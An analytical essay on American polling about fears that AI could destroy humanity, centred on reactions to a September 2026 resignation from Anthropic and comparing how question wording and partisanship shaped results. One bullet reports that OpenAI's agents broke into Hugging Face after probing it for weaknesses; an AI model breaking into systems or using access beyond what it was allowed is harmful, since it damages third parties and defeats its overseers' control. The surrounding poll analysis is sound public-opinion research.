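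How highly people rank AI among their concerns also depends on how pollsters ask. In the 15-country poll of June 2026, which asked about the next five years, just over a third of respondents put AI among their top concerns. The Argument's poll let voters choose only two issues, and AI came well down the list, as it did in Seismic's 2025 survey.

### A resignation and an estimate

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) quotes him accusing the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

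The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him up. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. According to Axios, this made the warning "vastly more explosive", and Coxon's post passed 110 million views.

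These messages explain very little about the risk. The lines that news organisations repeated give a conclusion, a number and an admission, but no account of what the AI would want or how it would kill anyone. They are neither clearly vivid nor clearly technical. Coxon made a blunt accusation. Hubinger stated his conclusion just as bluntly, but gave a probability and a time limit and made clear that the estimate was his own.

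Journalists supplied the imagery. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe. On the BBC that Saturday, Coxon said that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at property in the countryside. His worst case was two years, or six months to a year in one scenario involving swarms of AI agents.

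Some coverage questioned the warnings. On 9 September The Guardian considered how seriously to take them and quoted Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who called Terminator scenarios a distraction from real issues. Three days later Vox described "the week the AI freakout went mainstream".

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that developers should deliberately pace the growth of AI's capabilities. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who also head AI companies, endorsed it. President Trump did not endorse it. When asked on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he had said, "No, I don't have any," and that he worried about failing to win at AI. He soon began calling the fears a hoax.

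### The polls that followed

Politico's poll began within a week of Coxon's post. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%.

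News organisations then made the result sound worse. Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), counted people who saw a moderate risk as fearful. Without them, the figure is 37%. The headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) went further, although the article gives the figures accurately and adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

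CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Harming people includes acts far less severe than destroying humanity, such as emptying a few bank accounts.

The highest figure, on 30 September, came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

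The three polls each asked a different question, so the increase from 53% in October 2025 to 63% and then 73% in September 2026 does not establish that belief rose. SmarterArticles nevertheless concludes from the Politico poll that "the belief rose on cue".

| Poll | What people judged | Headline figure | Strongest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% | 19% very concerned |
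| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | 20% very likely |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | Not reported |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | Level of risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% | 17% almost certain |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | 38% very concerned |

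Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could count as a sceptic in two of the polls and as worried in the other two. They would probably answer "not very likely" in the Yahoo poll, and they wouldn't call extinction likely in The Argument's poll. But they would tell Politico that the risk was moderate or significant, and they could tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned.

The word "concern" is also ambiguous. People asked how concerned they are that AI could end humanity might report how much the danger bothers them, given how likely they think it is. They might instead report how bad they think the outcome would be, and almost everyone thinks human extinction would be very bad. Quinnipiac's wording encourages high answers because "could", "potentially" and "threaten" each make the claim easier to accept.

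Adding a condition to a survey question has a similar effect. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who fully expects proper safeguards could also agree with that statement.

The share of people giving the most alarmed answer, shown in the table's last column, varies less than the headline figures. It was between 17% and 20% in 2023, 2025 and mid-September 2026, even though the questions differed. Quinnipiac's 38% is the exception. Its softer wording may be enough to explain the higher figure, but concern may also have risen during September, and these polls can't separate the two explanations.

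Wording affects the policy results just as much. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development, because AI is already "good enough", and carrying on, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. If a campaigner cites the Politico poll to say that half the country wants a pause, that half may include people who would have chosen a milder option if the poll had offered one.

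Quinnipiac repeated one question, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% thought it would, which the pollsters describe as little changed from March. The warnings may have affected people's views on survival, but they don't seem to have changed what people expected from AI in ordinary life.

### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

In 2023, concern that AI could end humanity was unusually non-partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that year. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

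Coxon can't have caused all of this. In March 2026, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race without naming AI, 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. The parties had also switched positions on AI in general before September. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The most obvious explanation is that Trump took office in between and made AI a national priority. The survey recruited people online by quota rather than at random, but sampling is unlikely to explain such a large switch.

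The size of the partisan gap seems to depend on which of the four things a poll measures. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters, and the two groups were equally likely to call destruction almost certain. The gap in concern between liberals and conservatives was 17 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a 24-point gap between the 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans who called AI's risks "very serious" in a poll taken between 18 and 21 September. The comparison is rough because the polls grouped people differently, by vote, ideology and party, but it fits the idea that party loyalty affects how much people worry about a risk more than whether they think it exists.

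Conservatives are still open to the warning. Forty-four per cent of Trump voters told Politico they wanted a pause and 40% wanted to carry on, even though the president was dismissing the danger that same week. Rutgers found that majorities of both parties favoured strict regulation. Campaigners who want to keep conservatives open have reason to avoid making the warning about extinction sound like a complaint about Trump.

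### Can extinction messages hold attention?

Trippenbach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most people notice messages about extinction only briefly before dismissing them. The strongest version of that claim fits poorly with what happened in September 2026, when a message that said almost nothing except that AI might kill everyone reached an enormous audience. Pollsters were still asking about the subject a month later.

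It is much less clear that the framing deserves the credit. Prominent people had been saying the same thing in much the same words since the 2023 statement, without anything like this response. If the message stayed roughly the same and the response changed, the cause probably lies mostly in what else had changed:

- **Real incidents.** OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and more details were still coming out. On the day Politico published its poll, newspapers were reporting that the agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack.
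- **Timing.** Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a value that Axios put as high as $2 trillion, so anything its staff said about safety was also business news.
- **Agreement at the top.** Chief executives who might have disputed the warning called for a slower pace instead.
- **A public already turning against AI.** In June, as McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, describe, concern was rising among young adults, who were worried about jobs. TechSpot's *Pew survey* gives the figures from the same research: 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 71% expected it to leave fewer jobs, up from 64% two years earlier. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement.

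These causes probably reinforced one another, and we can't tell from a single episode how much each contributed. We can't compare Coxon's post with an equally dramatic one about chatbots and teenagers, because nobody resigned from Anthropic with such a post that week.

Many of the 110 million views may also have come from people who scrolled past. The episode shows that extinction can get the public's attention. The polls described here all came out within about a month of the post, so they don't show whether that attention lasts.

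### Who delivers the warning

Coxon and Hubinger said nearly the same thing, but Coxon had left Anthropic, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting its products. Hubinger still worked there, and according to Axios, many people read his post as either a terrible blunder or a calculated attempt to make Anthropic's technology sound powerful before the share sale.

When Politico asked about AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity, about half of respondents thought the leaders believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

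People can believe a warning is sincere without trusting the person who gives it, so this is consistent with Quinnipiac's finding that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If a tobacco executive announced that cigarettes kill, you could believe him and still not want him in charge of public health. A warning may be persuasive because it goes against the speaker's interest, but the cynics dispute that AI warnings go against the companies' interest.

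Quoting executives didn't work on conservatives in the Engagious dial tests, so a speaker can't assume it will work. An insider who has resigned, such as Coxon or Hinton, is probably a better messenger, but that is a guess. To test it, researchers would have to show people the same words and vary only the speaker's name and job.

Quinnipiac's results also bear on what the messenger should say. Asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. This was three weeks after Coxon and Hubinger's warning, which was mainly about AI that nobody controls.

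### Ranking and acting after September

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC published a poll on 8 October that comes close to measuring priorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

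This is useful for a politician who has to choose between AI policies. It doesn't measure salience, because people rated each goal separately and could call all of them very important. It also compares AI goals only with one another. A voter who thinks human control matters more than beating China may still care most about grocery prices. One interviewee, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

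To find out whether the events of September changed how highly voters prioritize AI, a pollster would need to ask them again for their top two issues, as The Argument did in June. A rise from 6% to 15% in the share naming AI would mean more than any of the headline figures on extinction. Jain and colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs expected that only a crisis would change that share. Jain compared AI with abortion, where polls didn't show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. On that view, a resignation isn't enough because it doesn't immediately change people's lives.

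There is even less evidence about action. SmarterArticles says that "nothing happened" after the warnings. Its most exact measure is the turnout of about 300 people at a march past AI companies' offices in London, which the organisers called the largest protest ever held about AI safety. But the march took place on 28 February, more than six months before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how people responded to him. The post also notes that AI wasn't among the 16 worries in a Gallup survey that March. Respondents couldn't choose an item that wasn't on the list, so AI's absence reflects Gallup's questionnaire more than public opinion.

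Politicians did act, though it's hard to say how far voters pushed them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar formally unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September, but they had announced it on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post. Common Dreams quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) carried a photograph of people, described in the caption as "a small group", holding up signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

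None of these figures measures phone calls to legislators, donations or new campaign members. Those counts would be more informative than another poll, and campaign groups could publish their own weekly figures for the months around September.

A law can pass without the public ranking its issue first. California passed SB 53 in 2025, when hardly any voters would have named AI as a top concern. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and only 9% were opposed. Legislators therefore take little risk with the public by voting for such a law, but they also take little risk by voting against it if its supporters have other issues in mind on election day. The companies that would have to meet the standards will certainly still be paying attention to the issue.

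Votes are hard to interpret even when AI is an election issue. Ortutay and Sanders describe data centres as a prominent issue in major races before the November midterms, but a voter who opposes a data centre may be worried about electricity bills rather than extinction.
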